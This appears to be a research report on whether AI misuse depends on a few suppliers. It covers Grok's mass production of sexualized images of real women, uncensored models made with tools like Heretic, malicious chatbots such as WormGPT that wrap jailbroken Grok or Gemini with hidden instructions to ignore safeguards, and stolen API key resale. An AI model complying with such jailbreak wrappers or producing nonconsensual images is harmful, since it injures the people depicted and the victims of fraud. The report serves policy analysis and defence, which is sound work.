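Patane found a network of Facebook pages running ads for four services, which suggests that some promoters are advertisers for hire. Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools on Facebook and Instagram in roughly the two months after September 10, 2025. An affiliate who loses one client can advertise another, so promoters may change less often than the services they promote, although none of these researchers measured that.

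### Grok's two weeks

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that answers in the same public thread when a user tags it in a reply. In December 2025 xAI let users ask Grok to edit images, and they began asking it to undress women in photos the women had posted.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* how this differed from earlier abuse. Previously someone had to find a tool, get a photo and upload it, make the image in private, and then post it elsewhere. On X the photo was already there, and Grok published the result, often directly below the victim's own post.

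Requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

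The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of images over 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center extrapolated a total of more than 23,000. *Grok Unleashed*, by Bouchaud for the research group AI Forensics, covers an earlier period.

| Source | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
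| Bouchaud | 20,000, December 25–January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, December 29–January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children | 3 million in 11 days |

The estimates are more consistent than they first appear. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% in the Times count. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. It is less useful as a count of abuse because the Center did not look at the prompts and, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out, the figure can't separate altered photos of real people from pictures of people Grok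 invented. The Center also counted swimwear as sexualized. The Times figure of 1.8 million is the safer estimate for images of women, but it doesn't isolate real victims either. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that some adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention.

### What the restrictions changed

On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and on January 14 it announced technical limits on editing real people into revealing clothing. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and January 11. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

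The restrictions probably caused much of the drop, but other causes may have contributed. The peak had passed before the stricter rule of January 14, and by then the fad had drawn two weeks of condemnation. Requests also measure demand rather than what Grok produced.

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still making sexualized images of real people on request, although ISD thought it had apparently stopped. From February 19 to March 27, they repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about 2 million conversations, 50,041 of which contained a generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged possible cases, and one researcher reviewed every flagged case. The researcher confirmed 1,526 conversations (3.05% of the 50,041) in which a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had made it. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the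 person pictured, the share is 2.94%.

They had no data from before the restrictions, so they could not measure the change. Their definition was also narrower than those in the January studies, which counted any sexualized image. Still, the gap between 41% and 3% is probably too wide for the difference in definitions alone to explain.

The 1,526 cases in which people still got such images came from 839 users. Nine of them accounted for 20% of cases, and the 170 who appeared more than once (a fifth of the users) accounted for 56%, the same share as the busiest fifth of deepfake requesters on Civitai. The actual concentration on X was probably higher, because Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of conversations, and someone who made ten requests might appear in it just once.

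When X introduced the restrictions, they did not cover Grok's separate app and website, so people could still make sexual images there in private. In June 2026, a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over Grok's images.

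### Did Grok outweigh the specialist sites?

Grok produced far more public sexualized images than other leading websites in one 24-hour count. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok on January 5 and 6, while the other top five websites averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Grok's rate was about 85 times theirs if the 79 covers all five sites together, and about 17 times if it is an average for each.

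Nudification services normally give their images only to the customer, so outside researchers can't see them, but traffic figures allow a rough comparison with Grok. ISD's ten largest sites had about 1.8 million visits a day. The Times and the Center estimated that Grok made between 200,000 and 270,000 sexualized images a day at its peak. The sites would have matched that if one visit in every seven to nine produced an image. To equal Grok's total for the burst, they needed an image from only one visit in 50 to 90 over the whole three months. Most services give away the first few images, so that rate seems easy to reach, and the specialist sites probably made more images than Grok over the winter as a whole.

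Many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear, while the specialist services sell nudity and sex scenes. Grok's images were also far more visible, since anyone reading the thread, including the victim, could see them. Image counts can't establish which did more harm overall.

The Grok episode shows why it is hard to police nudification with a fixed list of tools. A list drawn up in November 2025 would have had no reason to include Grok, but six weeks later, because of one new feature, Grok was publishing more sexualized images than any site on the list. An ordinary photo editor can also come off the list by adding safeguards, as Grok partly did in January. Whether a tool counts as a nudification service depends on what its operator allows at the time, so a useful list needs regular testing of mainstream tools as well as searches for new specialist ones.

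Grok was also easier to restrict than the specialist services because one company controlled the model, the interface and the platform where the images appeared. No single company had that control over copied face-swap code. Grok's owner restricted it twice within a week, but only after the images had spread for about two weeks.

Grok also directed some X users to specialist nudification services. Patane saw users reply to altered pictures of women by asking Grok which app had made the pictures or which one was best, and Grok answered with the names of services and links to their websites. When ISD asked six chatbots, including Grok, for a list of nudification apps, however, all of them refused.

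## Who makes and spreads uncensored language models?

xAI could restrict Grok within days because it ran the model itself. No company has that power over uncensored models, because people run them on their own computers, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever happens to the original. More than a thousand accounts make uncensored models, but three accounts published about half of the compressed copies that run easily on ordinary machines. Many applications rely on one family of models, called Dolphin. It is much less clear how often people use these models to cause harm.

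### Counting the models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs, traces the models from their makers to the applications that use them and covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with missing safeguards, some of them in Chinese and Japanese. They also collected everything published by 15 producers they already knew to be prolific. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

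Filtering left 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets. A similar search of GitHub produced 44,705 results, which the researchers narrowed to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. They did not check a sample of the classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

Two earlier studies counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for similar terms and found 8,608 by September 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from 1,218 models known to be uncensored and trained a classifier to find others from their descriptions and links to known models and datasets. They had identified 11,598 by July 2025.

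Most of these thousands of models are compressed copies of others. Such copies made up 66% of the repositories that 10a Labs found and 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues found.

Models labeled uncensored generally comply with more harmful requests than other models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19%. Lin and colleagues similarly found that 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful questions, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

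### More than a thousand producers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models. Of these, 61% had published only one, and together those one-time producers made less than a fifth of the original models. The 22 most active accounts made 31%, or about 49 models each.

Production is uneven, but no small group controls it. If anything, the search method overstates the biggest producers' share, because the researchers collected everything from 15 prolific accounts and found the rest mainly through keywords.

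Producers of uncensored models mostly start from two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each accounts for about 30% of uncensored repositories, based on the shares that 10a Labs reports for Western and Chinese models. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed between 43% and 51%.

Producers' choice of base models mostly follows what is popular among developers generally. Qwen's share of all new adaptations, as Lambert and Brand found, is even larger than its share of uncensored ones, so producers of uncensored models seem, if anything, to favor it less than other developers do. Some producers also have their own preferences. The prolific producer huihui-ai takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, while another, which covered 72 base-model families in 79 days, takes 83% from Western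 ones.

### What Heretic did to output

Until late 2025, uncensoring a model required knowing how language models function internally. Heretic, a free program released on GitHub that autumn, automates this. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's new original uncensored models. In early 2026 its share was 54%.

Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The later period accounts for roughly 44% of all the originals in the study. The number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

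Heretic's users often made more than one model. They made 4.6 each on average, and 48.7% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who retrained models on new data.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it made 54% of the new models throughout those months, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89. Part of that gap exists because 89 is an average over nearly two years of growing output, so the rate just before Heretic's release was probably higher. Some producers may also have used Heretic without mentioning it, since 21% of the originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

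At an average of 4.6 models per producer, Heretic's share of output would account for roughly 180 identifiable users, but more than 400 new producers appeared. Either many people used Heretic without crediting it, or hundreds started producing models for other reasons.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. These models were uncensored with a popular family of methods that includes Heretic.

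Over half of new production now depends on one program, Heretic. Its code is public, as the face-swap code was, so people who already have a copy would keep it even if GitHub removed it. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if platforms remove abliterated models. He regards AI models as neutral tools and objects to a few companies deciding what the models may answer.

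### The accounts that repackage them

At least 1,011 accounts redistribute uncensored models by publishing compressed copies of other people's work. Most of these redistributors are not producers, and only 24% of producers also publish compressed copies.

Counts from 10a Labs show how few of these accounts matter:

| Redistributor | Copies | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | A team that takes public requests |
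| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | An account that favored uncensored models, now gone from Hugging Face |
| A student developer | 364 | 4% | Describes the account as part of mradermacher's team |
| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | About 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | A three-person automated conversion service |
| At least 1,006 others | 3,614 | 44% | No account with more than 127 copies |

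The top three accounts published 52% of the copies. Although more than a thousand accounts published copies, the concentration is about the same as if six or seven accounts had published equal numbers. This effective number of redistributors is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The five largest accounts contribute 0.143 to that sum, and the others, with at most 127 copies each, add at most 0.007, so the effective number is between 6.7 and 7.0. Counting mradermacher and the student as one operator lowers it to between 5.5 and 5.7.

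Longpre and colleagues found that the repackaging of ordinary models is also concentrated in a few accounts. Accounts with automated systems and spare computing power have an advantage, whatever kind of model they handle. Mradermacher's public request page has about 3,000 discussions, so its output partly reflects what users ask for.

It is harder to say how far these accounts specialize in uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of the student's. But the student has published more than 26,000 models, and the 364 uncensored ones are about 1.4% of that. The percentages may cover only the repositories that the searches found, in which case mradermacher's true figure could be far below 80%. The true share matters because banning such accounts would also remove any ordinary models they host.

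### An average of 2.4 copies

10a Labs reports that each original has been repackaged an average of 2.4 times, its main evidence that the models would remain available if the originals were removed. One producer, huihui-ai, raises that average. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of its 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Huihui-ai's models make up 5.5% of the originals but account for 22% of the copies. Without them, the average falls to 1.9.

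Redistributors made 73 copies of one especially popular uncensored model. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned it from the creator of the Dolphin family of models.

Copies are concentrated among the models people most want, so many originals may have none. Removing the only version of an obscure model could well make it unavailable to people who haven't already downloaded it.

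### When a large redistributor disappeared

After the researchers collected their data, Triangle104's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether the platform or the account's owner removed them. The account had hosted about 11% of the compressed copies in the study.

10a Labs says that copies of these models persist elsewhere, which is plausible because mradermacher drew on the same pool of originals and the producers kept their own versions on separate accounts. However, the company did not report how many of the 936 files had equivalents elsewhere or whether downloads of the remaining copies rose. The disappearance shows that a large account can be lost without ending the supply, but it does not show how much harder the models became to find.

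Lin and colleagues provide firmer evidence that models spread beyond one site. They searched five other hosting platforms for the 11,598 models they studied and found 3,826 (33%), almost all on two Chinese platforms, OpenCSG and ModelScope. Some of these sites copy models from Hugging Face in bulk to attract users, so a model can spread without anyone deciding to preserve it.

Redistributors are also easy to replace. The software for compressing models is free, and Hugging Face offers an online service that does it. The leading accounts have changed before. Sokhansanj notes that an account called TheBloke created many popular compressed models and then became less active.

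10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain. It is the most concentrated of the stages run by hobbyists, and action against three redistribution accounts would affect more files than action against three producers. But it is a weak chokepoint, because other people could supply anything those accounts control.

Hugging Face is a better candidate, since the producers and redistributors in all these counts publish there. Its record so far is mixed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in early October 2026 the platform removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, while other uncensored models by the same creator stayed up.

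### What the downloads show

Downloads give a rough check on these file counts. Sokhansanj had download figures for about 90% of the models, spread over 1,303 accounts. The top five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads, the top ten had 76.8%, and the top 20 had 85.8%. Mradermacher had 18.5% of the models and 21.5% of the downloads.

The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the "top 5%" of accounts, and 10a Labs repeats this as a share of models produced. The "5%" must be a mistake, because 5% of 1,303 accounts is 65, and 65 accounts cannot have only 60% of the downloads if the top 20 have 86%. The 60% belongs to the top five accounts. These accounts host models and include redistributors, so the figure is not evidence that a few people make most of the models.

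The total was about 43 million downloads, which is not much by Hugging Face's standards. One ordinary Qwen model had 38 million.

It isn't clear how much of that traffic goes to compressed copies. Sokhansanj estimates that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which would make redistributors much less important than their file counts suggest. However, that estimate relies on names and tags and treats unlabeled models as uncompressed. It also conflicts with mradermacher's 21.5% share, since that account's uncensored models are largely compressed copies. Compressed copies therefore probably account for well above 10% of downloads.

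Lin and colleagues report much larger download counts, but their definition includes any model without adequate safeguards, even if nobody removed them. Their ten most downloaded models are nearly all ordinary general-purpose ones, such as Mistral 7B, with almost 20 million downloads, and the older GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Those ten have 85 million downloads, close to half the total for all 11,598 models. Students, companies and automated tests probably account for many of these downloads, so we can infer very little about misuse from them.

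Even an accurate count of downloads would not show what people do with the models on their own computers. People who spoke to NPR mentioned legitimate reasons for wanting a model without safeguards, including security research and simulating terrorist attacks for police training. NPR also reported that a cybercrime forum user wanted help making scam calls, and another member pointed them to Heretic. These accounts do not show which kind of use is more common.

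### One model family and one registry

Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and another 16% are document-processing tools. The rest include coding tools and sexual role-play applications.

Dolphin models power 499 of these applications, or 30%. One developer created the family and has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, including compressed copies. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, a program that downloads models from an online library and runs them on the user's own computer. The library includes Dolphin by default, so a programmer can easily add it to an application. Ollama appears in 43% of the applications' documentation files, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

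The timing supports the idea that convenience matters more to programmers than the number of models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, when Ollama's library was maturing and before Heretic multiplied the supply of models.

The evidence for Ollama's role has two weaknesses. A documentation file may mention Ollama because it is a common way to run local models, including those obtained elsewhere. 10a Labs also did not look at ordinary applications, which may mention Ollama just as often and may have multiplied just as fast. Dolphin's share could be somewhat inflated too, because the researchers searched GitHub partly by model name and would have missed applications whose models were not on their list.

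Dolphin's lead also depends on counting applications rather than stars, a measure of interest. Huihui-ai's models power only 109 applications, but those have 4,264 stars, which is more than Dolphin's applications have and more than a third of the total for all 1,643. The average application has about seven stars, so most probably have few users.

Commercial websites favor different models. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 65 web services that advertised uncensored chat, and 52 of those services offered uncensored open models. The most common, a model for sexual role-play and storytelling, was available on 18 of the 52 sites, while the most common Dolphin model was on six. Most of these sites sell sexual role-play, which explains why they favor the role-play model.

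Nearly four-fifths of the sites offered more than one model, so losing a popular one would not force many of them to close. Customers also cannot always tell which model a site uses. One role-play service had renamed two Dolphin models, which the researchers identified from users' discussions. Sites that look unrelated may therefore run the same model, as nudification services may do with image models.

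### How many applications are malicious?

10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That figure is quite uncertain because it comes from a single pass by an automated classifier. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgment, and the company did not measure its error rate.

The categories are also loose. An application counted as malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud or writing malware, or if it produced content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. That last criterion could include a good deal of legal sexual fiction. All other applications were labeled ambiguous, including some document tools, and the results have no category for harmless applications.

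The totals suggest that the classifier used the label broadly. The study lists 257 cybersecurity tools, nine dedicated malware generators and 92 projects for sexual role-play or storytelling, which add up to 358 if the types don't overlap. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 would have to be general chatbots or other kinds of application.

Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reviewed GitHub projects by hand. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, but the same team also found ten websites that offered hacking help or malicious code.

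Some of the gap may be real, since the 10a Labs count is later and seven times larger, and its search terms covered types of application as well as model names. The count includes at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. But much of the gap could come from comparing human reviewers' judgments with those of an unchecked classifier. At the 6% rate, about 100 of the 1,643 applications would be malicious instead of 411.

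## Do malicious chatbots and malware kits depend on a few suppliers?

Malicious chatbots are language-model services sold or shared for crime. Some people pay for them even though anyone can download an uncensored model for free. These services copy the older trade in malware kits, which are ready-made attack software or rented attack services. Many people sell malicious chatbots, and the services come and go quickly, but in 2023 about nine in ten of those that researchers could trace ran on models from one company, OpenAI. The evidence since then is mostly individual cases, and in the most serious ones the attackers used ordinary assistants and coding agents.

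### How criminals rent their tools

Malware kits divide the work between people who build tools and people who use them. Four kinds are common:

- Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developers typically maintain the program and the payment pages, while affiliates break into networks and give the developers a cut of each ransom.
- Password-stealing software copies saved logins from infected computers. Its builders charge a subscription, and the subscribers spread the program and use or sell what it collects.
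- Phishing kits supply fake login pages, and some sellers also host them.
- Attack-for-hire sites flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The customer only has to choose a target and pay.

As with AI tools, measured concentration depends on what is counted. A ransomware program with a hundred affiliates is one supplier but up to a hundred attackers, and an affiliate can work with several programs. Market shares are also estimated from incomplete data. Many ransomware counts use the victims that gangs name on their websites, which leaves out victims who paid quickly, so the leading program's share of named victims may differ a good deal from its share of attacks.

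A shared name doesn't always mean a shared supplier either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that the affiliates were part of one operation, but they had their own tools and working methods. One ran a shop for stolen payment-card records, and another specialized in breaking into software companies to reach their customers' data.

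### What the 2023 chatbots ran on

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful count of malicious chatbots. It is an earlier project by some of the researchers who counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. They collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised malicious chatbots, for 14 services in total. The researchers also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model, and found 198 projects that produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages.

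They identified the underlying model for all 198 projects and for seven of the 14 services. Where a seller supplied the source code, they read it. For other services they watched network traffic or checked the hosting page. In three cases they trained a classifier to recognize which of six candidate models had written a reply. Its precision and recall in testing were both 0.87, and its answers agreed with the other evidence, but it could not have recognized a model outside those six.

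| Model | Developer | Paid services | Public projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 3 | 174 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0 | 6 |
| Davinci-003 | OpenAI | 2 | 0 |
| Davinci-002 | OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | 0 | 14 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 0 | 2 |
| Pygmalion-13B | PygmalionAI, from Meta's Llama | 0 | 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Tap, from Meta's Llama 2 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI's models powered 186 of these 205 chatbots, or 91%. The effective number of model developers is 1.2, close to a monopoly. The people offering the chatbots were much less concentrated, with 11 vendors selling the 14 services and 163 accounts publishing the 198 public projects. One vendor posted 11 of the 25 underground listings, but those were advertisements, not sales.

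OpenAI's lead may have little to do with criminals in particular. Nearly all of the chatbots in the count came from Poe and FlowGPT, where builders choose from the models on offer, and GPT-3.5 was a natural choice for any purpose in 2023.

The count also doesn't reflect how much each project was used. On FlowGPT, the malicious projects averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. A few very popular malicious projects could account for the higher average, so it doesn't show how concentrated the use was.

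Better evidence of dependence came on January 4, 2024, when OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Three of the nine services the researchers had obtained ran on these models and stopped working. Their sellers could have switched to a newer model with a jailbreak or to an uncensored model. Two more services disappeared when their websites shut down, leaving four in operation by March 2024.

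Nearly all the advertisements lasted longer than the services. Of the 25 listings, 24 were still up at the end of the study, so counting listings would have badly overestimated the number of working chatbots. Some services may never have worked for customers. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a third service and received nothing, and forum users complained of similar experiences.

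The money involved was modest. Most services charged monthly fees of up to $199, while one conventional malware product on an underground forum cost $399. The researchers traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between July and September 2023. That suggests WormGPT, the best-known malicious chatbot of the time, made fewer than a hundred sales through those addresses.

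### One name on several models

WormGPT became famous in 2023 and closed within months, which its creator blamed on media attention. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, it ran on GPT-J, an open model without the restrictions of ChatGPT. Other sellers then used the name. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, described the name as a recognizable brand for a new class of uncensored models.

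The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that Simonovich traced two later versions to their underlying models. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The other, which a different seller advertised in February 2025, was a Telegram bot that passed users' messages to xAI's Grok, along with hidden instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. That seller added little more than the instructions and a storefront.

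These two may be unusually simple. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that sellers usually assemble such products from open-source models and other tools.

Services with different names have also turned out to be thin layers over mainstream models. The sellers of Xanthorox, a toolkit for writing malware and phishing messages, advertised it as a private AI that ran on its own servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source add-ons (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026). The commercial models included Google's own Gemini, according to the trade publication Cloud Wars. Buyers' requests therefore went to commercial AI companies, which those who chose Xanthorox for its privacy probably hoped to avoid.

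The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that FraudGPT, on sale since mid-2023, had also moved from standalone models toward basic wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones. Most buyers use it to organize fraud, for example by drafting scam scripts and fake login pages, rather than to write complex malware.

| Service | Date | Underlying model | Could the model's developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
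| Original WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J | No, because anyone can run a copy |
| WormGPT version | October 2024 | Mixtral | Not if the seller ran a copy |
| WormGPT version | February 2025 | Grok | Yes |
| Xanthorox | By February 2026 | Commercial models, including Gemini | Yes, each company for its own model |
| FraudGPT | By 2026 | Jailbroken commercial models | Yes, each company for its own model |

The five examples are not a representative sample of the market, and researchers may find it easier to identify a thin wrapper than a well-built private service. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Flashpoint, another security company, suggests less dependence on a few suppliers. Flashpoint concluded that in the first half of 2026 criminals could easily get packaged models trained for cybercrime and run them on their own machines.

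Both findings could be true, because people who sell a service and people who run their own model have different needs. A seller wants strong output at little cost and can replace a banned account. Someone with the skill to run a model locally gains privacy and pays no subscription. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for the commercial services WormGPT and FraudGPT.

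### Stolen and resold access

Criminals also sell access to mainstream models, usually through API keys. These are password-like codes that let a program use a company's models and charge the use to the key's owner. Companies sometimes leave their keys exposed in public code, apps or websites, where thieves can find them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that the company calls Storm-2139 and has taken to court. Members used customers' exposed credentials to get into their accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. They then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

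Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. Two months later it named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's allegations in this civil case describe a division of labor much like that of a malware kit, in which creators built the tools, providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. Microsoft's diagram of the network shows two creators and four providers.

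A person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of Storm-2139's intermediary servers had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and Microsoft suspected that several of the emails its lawyers received came from members of the network trying to shift the blame. If the figure is right, half a dozen people supplied thousands of others with stolen access, but that still wouldn't show what share of all stolen access went through Storm-2139.

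By 2026 the trade had more layers. Anthropic found that some criminal groups existed only to steal AI credentials, which they sold to brokers. The brokers often supplied fraudulent resellers, who offered cheap access and replaced each stolen key as it ran out. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a related business whose operators registered accounts automatically, abused free trials and sold anonymous access to premium models.

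One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. The customers seem not to have noticed the switch, at least at first. A count of storefronts by advertised model would have wrongly attributed this traffic to Anthropic.

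Stolen keys also hide attackers from the companies that run the models. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell the key, use computing that someone else pays for, and make the activity appear to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

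### What serious attackers use

Many of the attackers described in AI companies' own reports used the same products as everyone else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write programs and run commands.

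Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the likely impact. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between accounts that used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only coding agents, even though the scoring gave extra points for coding agents and programmatic access.

The 80% figure may overstate Claude Code's role in overall misuse of Claude. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify, and someone who gives a coding agent a long job probably leaves a fuller record than someone who asks a few questions. A reseller can also route many customers through one account.

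About two-thirds of the accounts (560 of 832) had used Claude to develop malware. This could reduce demand for malware kits, since someone who can get an assistant to write a tool has less reason to rent one. If many attackers switched, they would depend on model developers instead of kit sellers. These figures can't show whether this is happening, because they don't cover kit sales, and some of the 560 may be kit sellers improving their products.

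State-backed groups also use ordinary assistants. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code and open-source security-testing tools to target roughly 30 organizations, succeeding in a handful of cases. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that groups backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia had used AI models to research targets and write phishing messages, with many examples involving Gemini. In May it added that attackers most commonly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

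Fraud follows a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, had used ChatGPT accounts for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and said attackers were gaining speed from its models but no new offensive capability. In later cases, Anthropic described lone operators running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier, which suggests that speed itself can change who is able to attack.

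Early malicious chatbots were of little use to such attackers. Lin and colleagues asked nine of the 2023 services for programs to exploit two known flaws, and none of the 22 programs that compiled worked against the real software. In a separate test, 83 participants recognized 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails. Newer services built on newer models are probably much better, but a seller who passes requests to Grok or Gemini can't easily offer a stronger model than the one its developer sells directly. The seller adds a working jailbreak, anonymity or convenience.

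Many attackers share one kind of specialized tool, the public framework that chains a model's actions into a longer attack. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several operations that ran on such frameworks or programs derived from them, while other groups built their own. Like the face-swap code and Heretic, these frameworks are public and hard to withdraw.

### Why the companies' reports cannot give market shares

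Each company sees mainly the misuse of its own products. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on the Chinese espionage campaign, but thought attackers were probably using other leading models in similar ways. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI said it was only one part of the AI world and welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports because they added to what was known.

Adding the reports together wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic counted 832 accounts, while OpenAI counted 40 networks, each of which may have one member or hundreds. The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report were its most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The same attackers may also appear in several reports, since OpenAI has increasingly found people using more than one company's models. For example, one influence operation that OpenAI banned had used ChatGPT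 to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

The reports also inevitably make ordinary assistants look important, because company logs don't include people who use only local models. They can show that capable attackers use mainstream products, but they are less reliable for estimating how many do. Google avoids part of this problem because it also investigates break-ins and underground markets. In May 2026, it reported that criminals had almost certainly used an AI model to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, though it did not believe the model was Gemini.

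A malicious chatbot that relies on a commercial model will appear in the model provider's logs as just another abusive account. Some banned accounts may therefore be the back ends of criminal services, so banned accounts and criminal services can't be neatly separated.

### A few model makers or many interchangeable sellers?

The 2023 count, the services that ended when OpenAI retired two models, and the later wrappers around Grok and Gemini are evidence that these tools depend on a few model makers. The trade in stolen keys is further evidence. Criminals could run an uncensored model for free, yet they steal and buy access to commercial ones, so they must think the commercial models are worth the trouble. For demanding work, they therefore have a fairly short list of companies to choose from.

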